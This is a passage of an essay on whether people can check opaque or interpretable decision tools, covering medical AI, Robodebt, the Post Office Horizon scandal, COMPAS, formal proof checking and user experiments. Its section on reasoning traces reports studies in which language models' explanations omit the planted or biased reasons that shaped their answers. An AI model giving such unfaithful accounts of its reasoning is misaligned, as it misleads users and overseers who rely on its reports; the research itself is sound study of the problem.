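The dispute is sharpest in medicine, where a less accurate tool can lead to deaths. London, who compared opaque tools with aspirin and lithium, called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be lethal.

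They argue first that doctors may refuse to use an opaque tool, in which case its accuracy does not help patients. Even if this refusal is mere prejudice, it gives designers a reason to build a tool that doctors will use. The formula shows that this could matter a great deal. Suppose doctors keep only 90 per cent of the right answers from the opaque tool but 98 per cent from the inspectable one, and correct 10 per cent of the wrong answers from each. The opaque tool's final accuracy falls from 92 to 84 per cent, while the inspectable tool's falls only from 88 to 87 per cent.

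But in this example the inspectable tool does better because doctors trust it more, not because it helps them find more errors. A hospital might get a better result by showing its doctors the opaque tool's track record, if that persuaded them to stop rejecting right answers.

Hatherley and colleagues also say that accuracy is not always what doctors most want. They cite a study in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of tissue, which they would then examine themselves. This is a good reason to accept a less accurate tool but a weak reason to demand an interpretable one, because a pathologist can examine an area just as well when an opaque tool has circled it.

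Their most important argument is that an accurate diagnosis does not automatically make a patient healthier, because her health also depends on how her doctor interprets the tool's output and acts on it. They point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had benefited patients. This is a fair objection to judging medical tools by accuracy alone. However, it applies equally to interpretable tools, and Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate tool that their doctors could understand.

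The two sides disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London would accept a less accurate model if there were good evidence of compensating benefits, and Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque models. They disagree mainly about who has to produce the evidence. If a hospital knows that one tool misses more cancers, it seems reasonable to ask those who prefer that tool to show that doctors using it catch enough of the cancers it misses.

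## What happened when tools that could be inspected were wrong?

Being able to inspect a tool helps a bank only if someone finds and fixes its faults. Three well-known tools had faults that a person could describe in a sentence. Researchers caught the fault in one before it could harm a patient, a hospital abandoned another within days, and the Australian government kept using the third for more than four years. In two other cases, the people judged by a faulty tool could not examine how it worked.

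### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that they scored 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

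A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, learned a strange one that rated patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept the earlier ones alive.

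Everyone on the project could read the rule and see that it was odd, even without medical training. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the system learned the rule one night, and at the next project meeting the researchers asked the doctors about it, who worked out the likely explanation.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might have received more intensive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. In his lecture *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the network might contain that the rule-based system had not learned. The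 project went ahead with logistic regression. That model also associated asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one number.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It has the form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. A doctor can view each one as a graph. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and an opaque method, random forests (0.846).

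The asthma pattern appeared again. This time, the researchers could delete its graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. They could also see that the model treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, probably for the same reason. The original project had not recognised either of these problems, although some of its models were readable. So people who can read a model may still notice only its most obvious fault.

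Tests on similar patients would have confirmed the asthma rule, so correcting it would probably have made the model look less accurate. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that the uncorrected model works well for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. A reliabilist can say that nobody had tested the model for choosing treatments, but the researchers saw the need for a different test only because they had read the rule.

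### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff would get the first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, based on age, job and state health guidelines, as The Stanford Daily reported in *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Employees got points for being 25 or younger, or 65 or older, and for working in jobs and departments where COVID-19 was common.

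The first list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training. Many residents were treating COVID-19 patients, while some of the senior doctors on the list were working from home. Most residents were presumably too old for the younger age group and much too young for the older one. They also had no assigned location in the hospital to enter into the formula, according to an email described in Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020).

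Some of this reflects a choice of aims. A hospital that wants to prevent deaths will favour older staff, and one that wants to prevent infections will favour those who treat infected patients. But a 68-year-old doctor who sees patients only by video is unlikely to catch the virus from them, so the formula also did poorly at identifying who was at risk of dying. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies medical algorithms, examined it for the San Francisco Chronicle. *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, in Government Technology, reprints his conclusion that the formula gave too much weight to the risk of falling ill and too little to the risk of infection.

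Stanford's administrators could read the whole formula, but the residents could not, and the hospital declined to discuss it with reporters. The journalist Karen Hao told Marketplace, in *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), that Stanford's leaders had blamed a complicated algorithm when it was just a set of rules turned into numbers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still mislabels the technique as "machine learning" next to a description of a rules-based formula.

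The residents found the fault by noticing who was on the list. Their representatives wrote that leaders had known about the error on Tuesday 15 December and had decided not to revise the plan before Friday. The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, declined to say whether leaders had known. He said that staff had published lists meant for review, and that the hospital began to correct this on Thursday. On Friday the residents protested, the leaders apologised for not acting more quickly, and the plan changed that evening. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated. Stanford dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk.

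Reading the formula might not have been enough to prevent this. One department head explained that most residents were due to get one of the first 10,000 doses, and that leaders had not realised almost none would get one of the first 5,000. That is hard to see from a list of weights, but easy to see by running the formula on the staff register and counting, which would also have worked with an opaque tool. The epidemiologist Andrew Beam suggested this kind of test in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020). He thought the developers might have assumed that the formula would work because they understood every factor in it. If he is right, the formula's simplicity made them less careful.

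### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had reported correctly, and demanded money back if she did not.

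Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the process, she would therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law.

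Anyone who knew the rule could work this out, and some officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It was harder for the people who received the demands, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year and a person might need payslips more than five years old to show that she owed nothing.

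The government also had a financial reason to keep averaging. The Royal Commission found that a February 2015 briefing to the responsible minister recognised that averaging was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income. The same briefing linked averaging to 866,857 planned checks and savings of about A$1 billion. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee a month later did not mention averaging.

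By the end of 2016, critics were publicly saying that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found that four other people it investigated, including the former minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

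Some people who looked at the rule identified the fault. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided several cases against averaging. The department did not appeal but carried on as before, The Canberra Times reported in *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal accepted averaging in 114 other decisions, which the Royal Commission criticised for not considering the relevant law. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

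By then the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from hundreds of thousands of people. It had collected only part of this, and in 2020 it agreed to repay more than A$720 million. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. A court approved the latest compensation settlement in June 2026, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

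The repair calculation for the bank's loan tool assumed that the bank would fix any fault it found. The department that ran Robodebt found the fault very quickly, but the people in charge took years to act on it.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and the subpostmasters who ran the branches generally had to make up any shortfall.

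Some of the shortfalls were not real, because faults in the software could make money appear to be missing. A subpostmaster could see the total on her screen and count the cash in her till, but she could not examine the code or the full record of what the system had done. Fujitsu's engineers could, and they kept a log of known errors. Some of them could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. So although Horizon was ordinary code that a programmer could read, it was opaque to the subpostmasters whose honesty was in question.

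Subpostmasters complained from the early years, but many believed the Post Office when it told them that nobody else had the same problem. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published several subpostmasters' accounts, and in 2013 independent investigators reported on two known faults. The decisive evidence came from Fujitsu's internal records, which 555 claimants obtained by suing the Post Office. In December 2019, twenty years after the first installations, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

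English law made the fault harder to expose. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended it. A subpostmaster who wanted to rebut the presumption then needed evidence of a software fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled the records containing that evidence.

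In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It distinguished records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from material that a device captures, such as photographs and text messages. The distinction seems sensible, since requiring proof that every telephone works would delay many trials for little benefit. A rule for software-generated records would still have to settle how much a prosecutor must disclose. A certificate that the system usually works would not have helped a subpostmaster whose branch had a rare fault.

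### Glenn Rodríguez's parole score

In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation. COMPAS, the risk tool that uses more than 130 factors, had given him a high score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler made his case widely known in 2017.

Rodríguez could see the answers that prison staff had entered about him, and he found one that he believed was wrong. The company that made COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not see how much that answer counted or show that it had raised his score. He could not persuade anyone to correct it, and he had to argue for parole despite the score. He won parole at a later hearing.

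Unlike the loan officer with the swapped digits, Rodríguez had no printed rule showing what difference a correction would make, but he did not need to see the weights to find out. Anyone who could run COMPAS could have changed the one answer and compared the two scores without revealing the company's formula. The Court of Justice later suggested a similar approach for the Austrian telephone customer.

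### Why some visible faults survive

People who could have found the cause of an error often had no reason to look for it, or couldn't do anything about it.

| Tool | Who could see the cause | Who wanted it found | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rules | Researchers and doctors | The same people | The same people |
| Stanford formula | Administrators | Residents | Hospital leaders |
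| Robodebt | Officials, lawyers and tribunal members | People with false debts | Ministers and senior officials |
| Horizon | Fujitsu's engineers | Subpostmasters | The Post Office and the courts |
| COMPAS | The company | Rodríguez | The parole board |

The pneumonia project was the only case in which the same people could inspect the tool, had a motive to correct it and had the power to do so. They were planning a trial on real patients, and none of them gained anything from the asthma rule. The Stanford residents had neither the formula nor a seat on the committee, but their employer needed them during a pandemic, and doctors protesting outside a hospital attract press coverage. People on benefits had much less influence over the department demanding their money.

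Skill also mattered, though it was not always technical. The pneumonia researchers needed doctors to explain the asthma rule. In the Robodebt appeals, the arithmetic was easy, but a tribunal member also had to ask whether the law allowed averaging.

These cases cannot show how often inspection works, because each is famous for a fault that somebody eventually found or suspected. Opaque tools may well have more faults that nobody has noticed. But the cases suggest that a fault is much easier to prove when a tool's workings are visible. Carney could rule against averaging by reading the rule and the statute, while the subpostmasters needed a long and expensive lawsuit to get the records that proved their case.

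The Royal Commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would have helped people with false debts to argue their cases, but Robodebt continued for almost three years after critics publicly explained what was wrong with it. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in her preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other official bodies had not hindered the scheme.

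Other recommendations deal more directly with that failure. Officials would have to attach relevant legal advice to new proposals, and departments would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations. The Commission also suggested a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not say that it should be able to halt a faulty system. Without that power, an auditor who found another scheme like Robodebt would have to persuade the department running it to stop it.

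## Can an answer be checked without knowing how it was reached?

If a program outputs 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, whether the program used a clever method, tried every number in turn or guessed. The subpostmasters had no such test for Horizon's totals, so they needed the records of how the system had produced them.

A loan forecast is harder to check than a multiplication, but a loan officer can still examine the reasons given for it. If those reasons are sound, it may not matter to her whether they also describe how the tool produced the forecast. Some philosophers conclude that people who demand to know how a tool reached its answer are asking for the wrong thing.

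### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend this view with a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. They imagine a man who gives blood because it is the easiest way to get tested for a disease he thinks he has caught. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. An AI tool may have no motives, but the distinction roughly matches the one between faithful and sound reasons.

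In another of their examples, a rule for allocating donated organs weighs all the right factors but also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Everyone can read the rule, and anyone who does will trust it less.

Courts of appeal show that people can review a decision without knowing what caused it. An American appeal judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons contain legal errors. She does not investigate what actually caused his decision, even if she suspects that he favours the police. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. A justification, in their sense, is a moral argument that people make about who benefits and who is harmed, such as an argument for treating the sickest patients first. They doubt that anyone should automate such arguments.

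They think post-hoc explanations provide neither kind of reason. LIME fits a simple linear model around one case, which is like fitting a straight line to a curve. The line can match the curve at one applicant but not everywhere, so the weights that "explain" her refusal may be wrong for the next applicant.

SHAP, another widely used method, borrows a formula for sharing costs. Suppose a taxi costs $10 for Alice alone, $15 for Bob alone and $20 for both. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she comes first and $5 if she comes second, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob's is $12.50. SHAP divides a model's output among its input features in much the same way. Two models that always give the same outputs would get the same shares even if they worked quite differently, so the shares are not a record of how a model computed its output.

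A second model could also write a justification for each individual decision. If the officer reads in it that she has overlooked the applicant's second job, she can confirm this and change her mind, whatever caused the first model's output.

A competent writer can find good reasons for many wrong answers. Most loan files contain evidence both for and against approval, such as a steady job and a missed payment. A tool can cite the job to approve the loan or the missed payment to refuse it, and both reasons are genuine.

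A justification that survives scrutiny is good evidence for an answer only if such justifications are hard to produce for wrong answers. Suppose a tool is right about 80 applicants in 100, and the second model writes a justification that survives the officer's scrutiny for all 80. If it can also do this for 18 of the 20 wrong answers, a surviving justification raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80 to 82 per cent. If it can do so for just 4 of the 20, the chance rises to 95 per cent. If it can do so for none, every answer whose justification survives is right.

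The comparison with courts has the same weakness. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, no matter how well the trial judge wrote his opinion. Presumably it matters because the judge could have written an equally respectable opinion for the other side if that side had paid him.

Comparing justifications can expose some of these problems without anyone looking inside the tool. Suppose that in one letter the tool refuses an applicant whose debt payments are 38 per cent of her income because the limit is 35 per cent, and in another it approves an applicant at 42 per cent because the limit is 45 per cent. Each letter is reasonable by itself, but together they show that the tool is not applying either limit consistently. Only someone who sees both letters can notice this, and she still won't know what produced the two decisions.

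### Do reasoning traces report what produced the answer?

The reasoning trace that a language model writes before its answer appears to show how the model reached that answer, but it can leave out important influences. Researchers have had evidence of this since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their written reasoning. In 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic found that the traces of newer reasoning models could have the same kind of omission. The 2023 finding is part of the background to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

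Hao and colleagues tested whether a trace's text affects the answer. They asked three openly available models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 questions whose answers almost always included a particular item. Then they planted a sentence in the trace as though the model had written it. Some gave an absurd reason for leaving the item out, such as that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. Others gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. Finally, they asked each model why the item was missing.

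| Model | Item still listed (absurd reason) | Item still listed (mild reason) | Explanation gives the planted reason (absurd) | Explanation gives the planted reason (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

Without a planted sentence, the item appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists, so the trace clearly influenced the answer. But the explanations usually omitted the planted reason. One explanation was that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. Even the model that usually gave the mild reason rarely gave the absurd one, which a user would most want to know about.

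In this experiment, a user would have learned more from the trace than from the model's later account, because the trace contained the sentence that changed the list. The experiment can't show how often a trace omits an influence, which was the problem the 2023 and 2025 studies found. A model might also report its own reasoning more accurately than it reports a sentence that somebody else inserted.

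A trace may not be a sound argument for the answer, even if it is faithful. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial arithmetic problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small language models only on correct working for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. At 15 operations, the models were right almost 99 per cent of the time, and right answers nearly always had valid traces. On the hardest problems, which had 23 operations, they were right 58 per cent of the time, and 31.6 per cent of the right answers had invalid traces.

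More than half of these invalid traces contained no mistake in arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in a step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to a manatee's other organs would still get the right total, so someone who checked only the sums would not notice the error.

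Other models in the study learned from traces from unrelated problems. They never produced a valid trace but still correctly answered 82 per cent of problems within the range they had trained on. Most of these were short problems. On problems with 15 operations, the models were right only about 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 15 per cent that always answering zero would have scored. When Puduppully and colleagues instead lightly scrambled the words of the training traces, accuracy hardly fell even on the hardest problems, and again no trace was valid. A trace can therefore help a model reach the right answer without being an argument for it.

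These models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the 31.6 per cent figure is not an estimate for commercial models. The researchers also did not measure faithfulness, so an invalid trace might accurately record bad reasoning, and a valid one might have played no part in producing the answer.

People also find it hard to tell which parts of a trace mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces for simple school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence out of four. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed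 on a sentence, it was the right one only about 40 per cent of the time.

In one of the problems, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and participants had to say what had led the model to write that each sprint is 60 metres. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." An earlier sentence that gives the distance is the more obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

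This result is less damning than it looks, because people who chose the sentence with the distance in it picked the one that best supports the conclusion, as anyone would when reading an ordinary argument. Reading this way is sensible for checking whether reasoning is sound, but it doesn't reliably show what produced the answer.

### Proofs that nobody can read

If a mathematical proof is good enough, nobody needs to know where it came from. Until the 1970s, mathematicians could assume that somebody had read it. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed this. He thought that a traditional proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and see that it was correct. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of the proof, so in his view mathematicians accepted the theorem partly because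 of something like experimental evidence.

Some recent proofs are much longer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and Alpöge says no human could check it all. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The day after his announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it.

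A Lean user writes the theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof in which every step follows explicitly from the axioms or from earlier results. The kernel, a small part of the program, checks each step and rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive the accompanying prose is. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, hardly any wrong answers have a justification that would pass this check.

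Mathematicians still have to trust a machine, as Tymoczko said, but they have better grounds for trusting it than they did in the 1970s. The four-colour proof depended on programs written for that one problem. Lean's kernel checks proofs on every subject, so its users have many more chances to find faults in it, and it is small enough for programmers to study. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Alpöge's proof would be just as certain even if his AI model were completely opaque.

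Timothy Nguyen, whose reply to the Fields medallists appeared in Proofs and Prompts, expects mathematicians' idea of a valid proof to change again. They have at different times accepted geometric constructions, symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs.

A checker can also find mistakes in proofs that people have already accepted. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians contributed to its proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete 43.1-million-line version of the proof in Lean, which the company's staff had produced in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents.

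*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports on the project's website a fault in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), identifies the fault as a false claim in a 1986 proof and gives the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, to prove a new result that fills the gap. According to the same report, the agents found 34 significant logical errors in the published proofs.

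The classification is true, so an infallible machine that printed only "true" would have been right about it all along. But mathematicians could not have used that output to find the faulty claim. They could locate and repair the error because the 1986 proof included its steps. Having the steps was not enough by itself, since the proof had been in print for about 40 years before the error was found.

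### What people still have to check

Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone mistyped the condition so that *n* had to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement would be trivially true, because no such number exists. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof wouldn't prove Fermat's theorem.

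Reading a formal statement takes far less work than reading the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. The company asked five outside physicists to assess it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how they checked that the formal version in Lean matched the actual problem. Fifteen days after the announcement, they said they were satisfied, but that they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

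How much people have to read to check a formal statement depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification of finite simple groups lists several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and if any of their definitions were wrong, a proof checked in Lean would establish a slightly different theorem.

Somebody also has to check the proof's assumptions. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) pointed out that telling people to write their proofs in Lean is not enough, partly because an author can add her own axioms. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unproved steps. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, asks what good a proof of several million lines would be with an undetected "sorry" in the middle.

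A program can detect both problems fairly easily, so people who publish large proofs report the results of such checks. When Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, its accompanying document listed 29,511 theorems, three standard axioms and two independent external checkers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told TechRadar (*Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*) that the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

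The checker can be faulty. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could have let someone prove any statement, including a false one. The bug came to light after Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that somebody had produced with AI. An independent checker did not have the same bug, but it had previously had a different one. Separate checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against someone deliberately looking for a weakness in each.

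The same method works on ordinary software. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* mentions researchers in France who have used it to find bugs in programs that calculate family benefits. The method would not have prevented Robodebt. The department meant to average people's annual incomes, and a checker could have confirmed that the program did this correctly. Only someone who compared the specification with the law could have found the fault.

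### What a checked proof leaves out

In a declaration that Tao published, 25 Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields and do not complain that its proofs are wrong, but they call problem-solving only a proxy for understanding. One of their complaints is that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, separate out the new methods or cite the earlier work they depend on. They add that new ideas "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject.

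Lean doesn't address these complaints. A formal proof contains every logical step, but it doesn't show which of a million lines contains the new idea. The medallists also point out that mathematicians choose problems for their students partly to develop the students' skills, and a student learns little from a ready-made solution.

Credit for an answer depends on how someone reached it. After OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied that it had any access to their work, The Straits Times reported. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because a copied proof is just as valid as an original one. Settling it would require faithful records of how the company's AI agents came to try that approach.

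### No certificate, no verdict

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes applying something like the mathematicians' rule to AI in general. When an output could affect someone's health, liberty or legal status, or influence public debate, an AI system could assert or deny a claim only if it supplied a certificate that people could inspect and challenge. Otherwise it would have to output "Undetermined". Jülich calls this "no certificate, no verdict" and takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody is entitled to assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it.

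A certificate could be a proof, or it could be a set of cited records and a calculation that other people can examine. A good track record or high confidence would not be enough. A system that was right 99 per cent of the time would still have to output "Undetermined" when it could show no grounds for a particular answer.

Jülich argues that the third answer is unavoidable. A system that always answered yes or no with a sound certificate would in effect have a method for settling every question within its scope. In most fields nobody has such a method, so a system without the third answer would sometimes have to give a verdict it could not support.

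The rule suits one of Jülich's own examples, a political chatbot. Someone who asks it a disputed question and gets "Undetermined", with a reason, can still examine the evidence and decide for herself. How the rule would apply to a loan is less clear, because no document can certify that an applicant will repay. The bank could certify the narrower claim that her debt payments are 31 per cent of her income, below its published limit of 40 per cent. Jülich's proposal allows for this, because "yes" would mean only that a claim met a declared standard of evidence, and the claim could still be false.

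The bank would then lose the opaque tool's forecasts for every application without a certificate. Suppose the tool judges 92 per cent of applicants correctly, and the bank can produce certificates for 600 of every 1,000 applications. If officers decide the other 400 and are right 80 per cent of the time, they will make 80 mistakes, whereas the tool would have made 32.

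## Do people catch more errors when they can see how a predictive model works?

A bank that chooses a less accurate tool because its officers can check it is relying on them to correct enough of its mistakes. In the earlier example, they had to correct 48 per cent of the inspectable tool's mistakes while keeping 98 per cent of its right answers. Many experiments have tested whether people get better at this when they can see a model's workings or an explanation of its answer. Most of the results are discouraging, and in one series of experiments seeing the workings made people worse at it.

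### Pricing flats in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four online experiments about the prices of flats in one part of Manhattan. Most participants had help from a model. Some could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. There was a short formula that used two facts about each flat and a long one that used eight. The short one was:

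price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the two formulas gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, for almost every flat. Any difference between the groups' estimates therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then priced twelve more. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the short formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people who used the long formula without seeing it. People with a model did better than a group without one, but the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats, so they would have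 done better still by copying its answers.

The researchers invented the last flat so that the model would misprice it. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the short formula priced it at $1,516,000. This was far too high, because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. An invented flat has no true sale price, but people without a model valued it at less than people with one did. Among those with a model, people who could see the formula stayed closer to its prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

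A milder test used a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for about $649,000, but the short formula predicted a price of $1,190,000. In both experiments, people without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with one. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction.

Anyone who read the formula could see that it wrongly added $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom flat for a third bathroom. People could also check the arithmetic, but it was correct, so checking it would only have confirmed the wrong price.

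### Did the formula distract people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people shown a screen full of coefficients were overloaded with information, and so paid less attention to the flat and missed its odd layout.

They also considered anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula had guessed accurately, so for the odd flat they were looking at a number that was much too high. Those who did not know it had often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower.

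The third experiment changed the order. A thousand new participants priced all twelve flats before they heard about any model, then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

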